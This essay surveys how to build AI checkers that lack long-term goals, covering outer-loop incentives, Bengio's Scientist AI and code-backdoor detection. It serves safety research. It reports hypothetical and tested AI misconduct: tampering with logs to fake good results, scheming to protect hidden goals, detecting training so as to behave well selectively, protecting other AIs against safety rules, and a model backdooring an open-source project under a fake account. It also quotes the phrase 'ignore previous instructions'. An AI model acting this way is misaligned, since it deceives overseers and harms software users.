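### Incentives from an outer training loop

A myopic learning rule can be part of a larger process that is not myopic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a game in which a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting adds half a point to the learner's score at the current step but subtracts a whole point at the next. Always cooperating averages 0 points per step, and always defecting averages −½. A myopic learner, with a discount factor of γ = 0, should defect because it gives the next step no weight.

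Simple myopic learners defected. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains several learners side by side. At intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Cooperators scored higher at these intervals, so the outer loop copied them. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though each learner's own training still had a discount factor of zero.

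This happened even when the outer loop compared the learners after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so its current score already includes the benefit. Even without an outer loop, the same correlation sometimes distorted the estimates of Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs, a myopic Q-learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

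In another test, learners had to predict two random numbers. The best prediction for each was zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable at the next step. Ordinary learners gave the correct predictions. Learners trained with the outer loop often gave a worse prediction that made a later problem easier. This is the more worrying result for a checker, because its job is to predict.

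Krueger and colleagues found a partial remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners among separate copies of the environment so that the next learner to arrive benefits from the previous one's sacrifice. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in most of the simple tests, although in one configuration learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where the outer loop had made recommendations more accurate but also changed the users' interests more.

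The experiments used very small systems designed to make the effect visible, so they do not show how often it occurs in large language models. But outer loops are easy to create by accident. A company that tries ten checkers for a month and keeps the one with the best record is selecting for whatever improves a checker's record over that month, including any influence it has on the cases it sees.

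### Preparing for later words

Next-token prediction is Barak and Edelman's standard example of a short-term objective, but training on it does not make a model's computation completely myopic. A language model can reuse its computations from earlier in a text, so when it mispredicts the tenth token, training adjusts the computation at all nine earlier positions. The model can therefore learn to compute information that is useful only for predicting later tokens.

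Wu, Morris and Levine tested how much language models plan ahead in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). They distinguish "pre-caching", in which a model computes something that doesn't help with the current token but will help with later ones, from "breadcrumbs", in which the information most useful for the current token also happens to be useful later. To separate the two, they trained models without letting errors on later tokens adjust the computations for earlier ones.

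On an artificial task that required preparation, the ordinary model almost eliminated its error, while the myopic one did little better than always answering zero. On ordinary text the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 reached a prediction error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that could see only the current token. Most of the benefit of earlier text was therefore available without pre-caching. But the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

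Rhymes offer a more direct test, because a writer can choose the rhyme first and build the line towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes how Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about grabbing a carrot. Before the model began the next line, it already had internal representations of "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the one for "rabbit", the model wrote something different.

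Researchers disagree about how common this kind of planning is in other models. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts a model as planning only if there is evidence that it represents a later word in advance and uses that representation to choose the words leading up to it. The paper reports such evidence in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that planning depended on model size. Changing the internal features for a rhyme altered the intermediate words in models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, but had no more effect than random variation in models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion.

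*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that, at the line break, models in all three families it examined contained information about the coming rhyme. Only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information when it wrote the rhyme. The others used the earlier word they had to rhyme with. Finding information about a future word inside a model is therefore weak evidence of planning unless researchers also show that the model uses it.

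None of this contradicts the "blah" argument. During next-token training the text is fixed, so a model can prepare for a later word but cannot choose its output to make that word easier to predict. This no longer holds when developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on text it has written, unless they reward each step separately. The rhyme experiments concern plans that end with the line, so they provide no evidence of goals that continue after the reply.

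### Faults discovered late

In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how companies could lengthen a system's horizon without meaning to. Suppose a company trains an AI system to write software. The company can judge the code by reading it and the system's explanations, or it can run the code and see what users report in the first hour. Running the code is usually more informative, so Christiano expects companies to do it.

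But training on results also rewards a system that makes the results look good, which it might do by tampering with logs or faking user reports. Suppose that months later the company notices that customers have stopped returning, works out what happened and trains the system not to do it again. Christiano points out that the system could learn not to tamper, or it could learn only to avoid tampering that the company will discover later. In the second case, the system now cares about events months away, although the company only wanted help with short tasks.

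Selection could have the same effect without training on the old incidents. If 95 per cent of systems had short-term goals and kept taking quick opportunities to cheat, the company would discard them and keep the 5 per cent with long-term goals, which behaved well because they were waiting for a later opportunity. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

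Edelman, whose views the essay reflects less closely than Barak's, replied that this argument assumes that companies would ignore the danger. He thought some of the damage would be visible, because even a superhuman system would struggle to hide everything. Companies already take expensive precautions against dishonest employees and shoddy accounting because they bear the consequences themselves. Edelman accepted that the argument would be much stronger if most of the harm fell on other people, as it does with carbon emissions.

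Christiano agreed that tampering would hurt the company but did not think the harm would lead to the right remedy. Any problem common enough to affect profits would also be easy to train away, at least on the surface. Companies that accepted the superficial fix would move faster, and others would feel pressure to follow.

Barak questioned whether developers should continue training a system after putting it to work. He compared the system to a consultant who arrives with thousands of years of experience and does one project. He also expected companies to divide the work among systems, so that one would propose a feature and others would write, review and test the code, each with its own measurable objective. He wanted the systems to have no stake in the code that the company actually used.

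Christiano also expected systems to check each other's work, but he doubted that dividing the work between them would solve the problem. A testing system rewarded for finding serious faults would exaggerate them if it could do so undetected, and training on exaggerations discovered later would reintroduce the longer horizon. He compared the owners to people with no knowledge of software overseeing senior engineers who care only about looking good that day. He was still fairly optimistic. He would accept a claim of a 75 per cent chance of avoiding the problem, but thought 99 per cent would be hard to defend.

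Barak's advice to stop training after deployment avoids Christiano's problem, but it also prevents the company from training a checker on mistakes found later. A backdoor that the checker misses in January may be an example the company can't get anywhere else, and the company will want to train on it in March. Adding the old code to the training set does not by itself reward long-term planning. But a "clean" verdict makes people less likely to check the code again, so if training penalises only the misses that people find, it may favour verdicts that discourage a second look.

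Another of Christiano's objections bears on the claim that long-term goals must be related to the training objective. A system with almost any long-term goal might try to score well in training so that training doesn't change that goal. Good short-term scores would then be compatible with many long-term goals. He estimated a chance of perhaps 25 per cent that this would become a serious problem and that simple remedies would not fix it.

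Edelman found this plausible but speculative. He thought that training would tend to favour the simpler short-term goal, because a system with that goal can learn good behaviour gradually over many episodes, while a system with another goal has to work out within each episode why it should behave well. He added that the second loss-of-control hypothesis holds only if every powerful short-term system goes wrong in this way. Christiano replied that occasional failures would still be serious if nobody could tell which systems had failed. His reply is fair for checkers, because a company that relies on one checker needs that checker to be sound.

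### Ignoring one's influence on other agents

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed making the goal itself myopic instead of relying on the length of the training episodes. He described systems whose objective concerns only their own next action and not its consequences. Such a system might, for example, try to give the answer that a trusted group of advisers would give. It could reason about the next ten years if the advisers would, but only to match their answer, not to bring about any particular future.

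As a proof of concept, Hubinger pointed to a decision rule called LCDT. A system that follows it evaluates its options as if its choice could not affect what any other agent does, including its own later versions. Under that assumption, the system has no reason to lie to a reviewer, because the lie cannot change the reviewer's decision, or to leave a hidden message for a later copy. Hubinger did not expect the final solution to look much like LCDT, because developers would first have to specify what counts as an agent. The rule also has a drawback for checkers, since one that ignores its influence on readers has no reason to explain a fault clearly unless its objective rewards clear explanations for their own sake.

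Yudkowsky objected that the proposal puts the myopia in the wrong place, because a design for a machine that must work for days in the physical world has to account for those days, whatever the official goal of the system designing it. A commenter called dxu, arguing from Yudkowsky's position, said that an accurate imitation of a far-sighted planner would copy any deception in the planner, while an inaccurate one would probably lose the useful planning as well.

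Hubinger agreed that imitating a deceptive planner would produce deception, but said developers should choose something honest to imitate instead. He considered a system myopic in the relevant sense if it had no incentive to deceive, however far ahead it reasoned. He expected this to be one of the easier parts of his plan, but Yudkowsky compared it to putting a bell on the cat. The objection is weaker for a checker than for the world-changing projects they were discussing, because people can already write honest reviews of small code changes for a system to imitate. It becomes stronger as the overseen agent's work moves beyond what those reviewers understand.

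## Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

A myopic system is still trained to earn a reward, even if the reward arrives within seconds. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a checker whose training does not reward results. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Training adjusts the predictor only according to how well it explains a fixed collection of past records. The name refers to a scientist who wants to understand the world and has no stake in how it turns out.

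Researchers have discussed AI systems that only answer questions, which they call oracles, since at least 2012, when Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined how people might control one. According to Bengio and colleagues, this work focused on containing a superintelligence after it had been built. They want to apply the restrictions during training instead, so that the system is unlikely to develop preferences. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that earlier writers also assumed developers would have to reward an oracle for making good predictions in the future, which would give it a reason to lie whenever lying would improve those predictions.

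Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals to two parts of ordinary training. A language model first learns to continue human text, and it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that people like, which teaches it to influence people. *AI Safety* (2026), which places Scientist AI within a wider set of safeguards, suggests that imitation could explain why some AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems. This behavior is risky for the system and does nothing for the user's goal, but it is very human. Scientist AI addresses the first problem by presenting human text in a form meant to discourage imitation, and the second by removing rewards for influencing anything.

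### Following one claim through the system

Bengio and colleagues use a claim from the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions to show how their system would differ from an ordinary language model. The claim, meant to replace gravity, is that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared, so a dropped cup meets the floor just as if it had fallen. An ordinary language model would learn to continue documents like this list.

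Before training, software rewrites the sentence as a record that the Society made this claim in 2025. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. The claim is false, but the record is true because the Society did make the claim. The software treats most text the same way, including text that is neither true nor false. For example, "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua said hello," which can be true or false. Only direct measurements, program outputs, and proven statements enter the data as plain facts. Bengio and colleagues specify what this step must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm.

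The predictor, which they call Q, then learns to explain the records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is what a perfect reasoner would believe after seeing all the data. The reasoner starts with a prior, P₀, which spreads belief over possible accounts of how the world works and favours those with short descriptions. It then gives more weight to the accounts that fit the dataset Dₙ, which contains n records. The probability of a statement y in a context x is then

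Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Nobody can calculate this exactly for every statement in English, so a neural network learns to approximate it. Training lowers an error score, J, which is zero only if Q matches the posterior on every question.

A second learned component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that might account for a record. These must include the claim itself, in this case that the Earth is accelerating upward, and might also include the statement that the Society's members share a mistaken belief. Q assigns a probability to each statement, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well the whole set explains the data. If a flat Earth were accelerating upward, gravity would seem equally strong everywhere, but measurements show that it is slightly weaker at the equator than at the poles. A mistaken belief explains the Society's web page without contradicting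 those measurements. Bengio said in the interview that even many people repeating the claim should not lead the system to treat it as true, because a shared false belief would still be the better explanation.

After training, a user can ask whether the Society will repeat its claim next year, and the predictor should give a high probability. The user can also ask whether the Earth is accelerating upward, and the predictor should give a probability close to zero. Bengio argues that an ordinary language model only answers the first kind of question, because it has learned what a person would write.

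Q can answer immediately, or more slowly by averaging over several sets of intermediate statements from the Explainer. The slower method helps with questions like whether a mathematical conjecture is true, where a good proof sketch justifies more confidence than a first impression. The system can also show the intermediate statements to the user. A separate program, the scaffold, uses the guardrail to check for possible harm when deciding whether to release the answer.

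The distinction between claims and facts is useful for a checker because an overseen agent makes claims too. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder of old backups and writes that every file has a copy elsewhere. With invented numbers, say the predictor gave this a 70 per cent chance before it read the note. It expects the agent to write such a note 95 per cent of the time when the copies exist and 60 per cent of the time when they don't, because the agent wants to finish the job. The note then raises the probability only to about 79 per cent:

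(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 0.79

If the agent wrote false notes only 5 per cent of the time, the same note would raise the probability to about 98 per cent. The predictor only has to estimate how often this source writes such things when they are false. It doesn't have to treat the note as true or follow it as an instruction.

### What the predictor means by "true"

All this depends on the predictor learning the intended meaning of "the claim is true". For most subjects outside science and mathematics, the training data contain only what people said, so the predictor could instead learn a slightly different meaning, such as "well-informed people would say so". The two meanings give the same answer except on the few questions that well-informed people get wrong.

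Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the intended meaning because it explains more of the data with fewer assumptions. A single fact about a chemical compound can account for a laboratory measurement, a textbook passage, a translation of that passage and an argument between two chemists. A predictor without that fact would need a separate explanation for each. A meaning that diverged from the truth would also have to remain consistent with every paraphrase and contradiction in the data.

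This is plausible for chemistry, where measurements tie statements to facts. It is less convincing for statements about what someone intended or whether a change to a program is suspicious, where there may be only opinions. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption that developers need to test. They suggest comparing the predictor's answers within pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim, and checking whether its answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They say nothing guarantees that the system will arrive at the moral truth on contested moral questions.

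They also prove that overconfidence becomes rare with enough training, assuming that Q approaches the posterior on the questions people actually ask. The share of those questions on which Q is more than 95 per cent sure while the posterior is less than 90 per cent sure shrinks towards zero. Q can still make a confident mistake on a rare question. A checker's questions come partly from the agent it is checking, so questions that were rare may become more common.

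### Training without regard to consequences

Consequence invariance restricts three parts of training: the error score, the rule that updates the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep. None of these may favour a predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. For example, training can penalise it for assigning the wrong probability to a bank failure, but not for giving an answer that causes one.

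This rules out outer loops like the one Krueger and colleagues studied. A company that follows the rule has to choose between predictors by testing them on the fixed dataset, not by how they performed in deployment. If a predictor misses a backdoor and someone later finds it, the company can add the finding as an ordinary record to a larger dataset and start a new training run.

But the rule applies to only one run at a time, and companies improve their products over many runs. If a company keeps only the designs whose earlier versions did well in use, it is still selecting designs by their consequences, although far more slowly than an automatic loop would.

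Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Imagine a shuffle, σ, that swaps possible futures the prior considers equally likely and leaves the past alone. It might exchange every future in which tomorrow's coin lands heads for a matching one in which it lands tails. The error score is consequence-invariant if

J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every such shuffle, where σQ is the predictor with its answers swapped to match. A score that rewarded a predictor for bringing about heads would change under the swap, so it would fail the test. The posterior itself passes, as they prove. So does a predictor that answers 50 per cent to everything, so the property alone doesn't make a predictor any good.

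One of their examples shows how the symmetry prevents steering. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The released prediction sets the chance of an upward move, anywhere between 25 and 75 per cent, so any forecast in that range comes true. A predictor with a hidden goal of bringing the number to 5 would forecast upward moves whenever the number was below 5. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat up and down symmetrically. If it pushes the number up from 2, it must push it down from −2, and at zero it cannot push at all. It therefore cannot drive the number to 5 from every starting point.

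The same predictor could still push the number towards zero from both sides, because that pattern is its own mirror image. Real futures also rarely have such neat opposites. The protection depends on how many suitable swaps exist and whether the predictor's language can express them, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They admit that the requirement is strong and hard to verify from a predictor's answers. They have also not fully worked out how the formal definition relates to the plain rule about training signals.

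### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even with an honest target, training might stop at a predictor that makes dangerous errors. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this. The designers choose a harmful event, H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. They compare the chance of H if people use the predictor behind its guardrail with the chance of H if the system never answers. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it raises the log-odds of H (the natural logarithm of the odds) by more than a limit, A_safe. For example, going from a 1-in-1,000 chance to a 1-in-100 chance raises the log-odds by about 2.3.

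The theorem groups predictors into narrow bands by their error score, so that all the predictors in a band are about equally far from the honest posterior. It states that at every step t of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, when the networks are still random. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within any band.

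The numbers in this table are invented.

| Error score | Dangerous share before training | Increase during training | Dangerous share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a billion | 10 times | 1 in 100 million |
| Medium | 4 in a billion | 100 times | 4 in 10 million |
| Low | 2 in a billion | 1,000 times | 2 in a million |

R_shell is 4 in a billion, from the medium band, and C_bad is 1,000, from the low band, so the theorem limits the probability of a dangerous predictor to 4 in a million. The true probability here cannot exceed 2 in a million, and the bound is higher because it combines the worst numbers from different bands. If training could multiply the dangerous share by a billion, the bound would be 4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

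The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous share is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. An average over the bands cannot exceed the largest share in any band, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The usefulness of this bound depends almost entirely on whether C_bad and R_shell are small.

### Are the two factors small?

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. To allow this, the predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a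 sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

The calculation is still misleading, because mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. Suppose one predictor in a thousand has learned that flattering replies are harmless. That error could lead it to approve all 10,000 replies, so about one predictor in a thousand would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues expect such a broad error to raise the predictor's error score and move it into a different band, and they require training to give real weight to questions about safety. But R_shell is determined by the worst band, so moving dangerous predictors from one band to another doesn't necessarily reduce it.

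A more detailed version of the theorem, in an appendix, avoids this problem by weighting each band by the chance that training ends there. Within a band, it limits the dangerous share to

exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ)

Here d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns of error become rare as d grows. N is the number of patterns that would lead to the harm. K_μ allows for a starting distribution that already favours dangerous networks, and K for training that happens to favour them. Since d is astronomically large, Bengio and colleagues expect dΨ to outweigh the other terms. They acknowledge that dΨ could collapse if dangerous errors hardly affected the error score.

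The argument for a small C_bad is that no training signal points towards harm. Because training does not reward consequences, it could favour dangerous predictors only if danger happened to correlate with quantities that training uses, such as the error score and its gradients. Consequence invariance makes a small C_bad more plausible but does not prove it.

The argument also assumes that the honest posterior is safe when used with its guardrail. This must be assumed separately because the guardrail checks one answer at a time, and small risks can accumulate across answers. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of H by 0.01 and the increases added up, the log-odds would rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The prior and the dataset must also be neutral, so that nobody has selected the data to make the posterior itself steer towards harm.

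Bengio and colleagues report no measurement of either factor and say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They propose a test that could prove them wrong, in which researchers would train many predictors, sort them into bands and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that it is, because a search can easily miss something as rare as one in a billion.

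Even if the claim about C_bad is false, the risk of using Q approaches the posterior's own risk as Q approaches the posterior. This simpler result requires only an accurate predictor and a safe posterior, but it applies only in the limit of unlimited training. The main theorem is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that companies will use.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Bengio uses an election to illustrate how a forecast can alter its own outcome. If voters trust an AI system enough to back whichever candidate it expects to win, then either forecast, "A will win" or "B will win", would come true if the system made it, so the system would be choosing the winner.

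The proposed solution is to make the publication of a forecast part of the question. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system released a particular number, q, as its forecast for y. A forecast is consistent if it is still correct after its own publication:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

The "do" means that somebody sets the value deliberately, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. In the election, a 5 per cent chance for candidate A and a 95 per cent chance might both be consistent. The scaffold then chooses between them by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm, so the choice isn't left to a learned network that nobody can interpret. But unless the system stays silent, the programmed rule still helps decide the election.

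Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose engineers will close a bridge if the system gives it at least a 50 per cent chance of collapsing. The bridge has an 80 per cent chance of collapsing under traffic if it stays open, and no chance if it is closed. Any forecast of 50 per cent or more is then too high, and any lower forecast is too low. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could release the forecast that comes closest to being consistent. Here that would be just under 50 per cent, which would leave the bridge open despite the 80 per cent chance of collapse, so the scaffold also needs a rule about safety.

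A mild form of this problem arises every day when a checker reviews commands. If it estimates an 80 per cent chance that a command will destroy the only copy of some records, the company blocks the command and the records survive. The estimate was still right, because it was about what would happen if the command ran.

### Hidden goals and unspoken beliefs

A network trained only to predict might still develop a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that a perfect predictor would output exactly the posterior probabilities, and could describe a schemer without being one. An imperfect predictor with a hidden goal would have to give many coordinated wrong answers to questions about safety. They argue that such predictors are rare to begin with and that training does not favor them.

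The reply is weakest against Christiano's worry that a system might score well in training only to protect a long-term goal. The goal would then contribute to the good score, and consequence invariance doesn't remove that link, although it does remove rewards for harm. In the theorem's terms, C_bad could be large even if the developers had followed every rule. Bengio and colleagues would count this link among the accidental correlations they expect to be small, but nobody can yet say whether they are right.

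A related worry is that a system may contain information that its answers leave out. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu called the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". A model that has learned to produce what people say will tend to answer as a person would, even if its internal workings contain a better answer.

Scientist AI deals with part of this problem. Its intermediate statements are in ordinary language, so people can ask about them directly. Q must also assign each one a probability, and the final answer depends on those probabilities. If the Explainer offers a pleasant reason that doesn't support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent and the error score will rise. The intended result, according to the summary of a talk by Bengio in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, is a system that may withhold knowledge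 but won't lie.

Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in words. They argue that such beliefs become dangerous only if they lead to a sustained pattern of wrong answers, so the danger again depends on the two factors in the theorem. But unexpressed beliefs can make a checker less useful even when they are not dangerous in this sense. If the predictor detects something odd in a login program but has no way to express it, the company receives an estimate that leaves it out.

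### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only harm that comes from goals or coordinated errors inside the predictor. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which may be the most common kind for an everyday checker. It also doesn't generally cover harm that a single ordinary mistake can cause. One low estimate might be enough to let a hidden password into service, and the argument that 10,000 errors are unlikely to line up doesn't apply to a single error.

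It also does not cover misuse. Someone could ask an honest predictor for help with an attack, or remove the guardrail. People must still choose H, which Bengio and colleagues consider very difficult. They also leave open whether the data contain enough information for even a perfect reasoner to recognise a given danger.

Bengio and colleagues also exclude adversarial input, which is text written to mislead the predictor. They think their design gives partial protection, because the system would record "ignore previous instructions" as something that somebody wrote and so shouldn't treat it as an order. They leave the analysis to future work, along with attacks on the training data or on the software that labels it. This is a serious gap for a checker, which mainly reads text from an agent that may try to mislead it.

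The theorem also covers only one predictor at a time, not several interacting predictors or agents that developers build on top of a predictor. *AI Safety* therefore treats Scientist AI as one component to combine with independent verification and operational controls.

### Experiments and criticism

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to build the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement accompanying the paper, mentions experiments to test the assumptions but gives no results. It also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper supports the narrower claim that the same training target serves both accuracy and safety if the assumptions hold.

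LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on existing language models rather than the Scientist AI design. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence of a text. They either blanked out part of the activity, as a common training technique does, or added random noise. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such traces to recognise that it is in training. If so, a system with a hidden goal could tell when to behave well.

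In July, Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff and that its immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as in development.

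The first version may not meet the theorem's conditions. The paper assumes a predictor trained from the beginning on labelled data, which is expensive. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio also described the cheaper option of continuing to train an existing model with the new objective. He said that this would forfeit the mathematical guarantees, though he hoped it would still make the model measurably more honest. An existing model has already learned to imitate and please people, so the later training would have to undo those habits, and experiments would be needed to show how well it did so.

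Some critics doubt that the design would be as sound in practice as in theory. According to the podcast's host, Robert Wiblin, others fear that it will arrive too late to matter because leading AI systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. An undated forum essay, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, raises a more basic objection, apparently to the 2025 version of the plan. It argues that nobody can learn what causes what from observation alone. Two things may occur together because one causes the other or because something else causes both, and finding out which requires intervening. The essay concludes that a system that never acts would understand the world less well than an agent that can experiment.

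A commenter replied that a system can learn a lot from simple assumptions, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Bengio answers that the predictor can learn from the recorded actions of others. It can learn what a drug does from a trial report, whoever ran the trial. A checker could learn from a server's logs what happened after thousands of earlier deletions, without deleting anything itself. The objection is stronger where no such records exist, as when an overseen agent does something nobody has tried before.

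## Searching code for backdoors

Code is a promising place to start using a checker that has no long-term goals, because most of the evidence is already in the files. Barak and Edelman's suggested uses for short-term AI include monitoring other AI systems and protecting software from hackers. When an overseen agent submits forty changed lines for a login program, those lines stay the same while the checker reads them. The checker can report a location and an explanation, for example that line 23 accepts one fixed password for every account, and a programmer can test the claim by entering that password.

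Still, the checker needs the whole program, not just the forty lines, because a line that is harmless alone can be dangerous in combination with older code. It also needs a description of what the program is for. A feature that lets a stranger control the machine would be a backdoor in a photo viewer, but it is the main purpose of a remote-support tool.

### Accidents and deliberate flaws

Most security flaws are accidents. For example, a programmer forgets to limit the length of an input, and a very long input overwrites memory that the program was using for something else. Flaws like this often make a program crash, so developers look for them by fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes.

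Ordinary use is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because it usually doesn't crash anything and works only for people who know the trigger. Its author can also make it harder to find by choosing where to put it and how to describe the change. But a backdoor has to provide some kind of access, such as to a file, a connection or the ability to run commands, and a detection tool can look for that.

The best-known recent case is XZ Utils, a compression library that nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux used, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). The library had one main maintainer. The attacker won that person's trust by first contributing harmless changes, as participants at an industry meeting recalled in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025). Versions released in early 2024 contained a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands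 on other people's machines through OpenSSH, a remote login program. Malware scanners had difficulty detecting the malicious code because part of it was in files that looked like test data, and the library's build scripts added it to the finished product. An engineer, Andres Freund, discovered the backdoor when he investigated why logins had become slightly slower.

A checker that read only the changed source code could have missed this backdoor, so the "fixed input" has to include build scripts, test files and the finished program. The case also shows that it is risky to judge code by its author's record. A predictor that rated the contributor as more trustworthy after every harmless change would have given its highest rating when the backdoor arrived. Some participants at the industry meeting said they assume any change could be malicious, whoever sends it.

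In a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to backdoor a real open-source project and used a fake account when challenged, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

### Clean source code and a dishonest compiler

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler altered to add a backdoor whenever it translated the login program. It also copied the alteration into any new version of the compiler that it translated. The source code of both programs could then be clean, so nobody would find the backdoor by reading it. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code would protect people who relied on untrusted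 tools.

David Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and expanded it into a doctoral dissertation in 2009. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an unrelated source:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler that should behave as the source code describes.
2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
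3. Compare the output, bit by bit, with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source code.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden addition, the two outputs should be identical, because two programs with the same source code should translate a given text in the same way. A hidden addition would make the outputs differ. The method assumes that translation involves no randomness and that the second compiler doesn't contain the same hidden addition.

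A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code. Somebody still has to read the source code, but the match makes reading it worthwhile. If an agent controls the tools that compile its source code, an AI checker's failure to find a backdoor in that code is only weak evidence that the program is safe. The comparison doesn't need AI, since any program that can tell whether two files are identical will do.

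### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

The simplest AI reviewer gives one answer to one question. In an experiment in *CASHEWS* (2026), a language model receives a source file and a short prompt, then rates how malicious the file is and reports its confidence in that rating. The model doesn't run anything or choose what to read next, so it is close to the non-agentic checker that Bengio and colleagues have in mind, although it was trained in the ordinary way.

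Commercial reviewers do much more. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an AI agent that receives a company's entire code repository, including its change history. The agent first writes a threat model, which describes what the software is supposed to protect and how. It then checks each new change against the repository and the threat model. It tries to trigger any suspected flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack can do no damage. It gives the human reviewer a step-by-step explanation, notes on the relevant lines and a proposed repair.

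A successful attack in the sandbox is much better evidence than a model's opinion. But using the sandbox also makes the reviewer more agentic, since it has to choose a series of actions to make the attack work. Aardvark is an agent by the definitions used here, and OpenAI calls it one. Such an agent could still be myopic if its training rewarded only the current review, but OpenAI's description doesn't cover this.

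### Measurements on planted backdoors

One of the best results for finding backdoors comes from Lily, a tool that isn't an AI model. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes how Lily extends fuzzing to look for suspicious behaviour as well as crashes. Lily compares two versions of a program. For each input, it records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm when an input causes the new version to make a combination of requests that it doesn't normally make and that the old version doesn't make for the same input.

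The researchers illustrated this with vsFTPd, a file-transfer program whose official release attackers once replaced with a backdoored version. In that version, entering a username that contained a smiley face gave the user full control of the machine. Lily's fuzzing eventually tries such a username, and the program opens a connection that no normal login requires. The infected release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines. Lily's report narrowed these down to seven and included the triggering input, so a person can repeat the attack.

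Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source programs with backdoors, some real and some invented for research. They ran each ten-minute test 20 times because fuzzing involves chance. Lily detected the backdoor in 90 per cent of runs on single changes and 83 per cent of runs on full releases, which bundle many changes. It found every backdoor at least once. One program was Sudo, which lets a user run commands as an administrator. Its backdoor was a built-in login much like the fixed password in the login program, and Lily caught it in every run.

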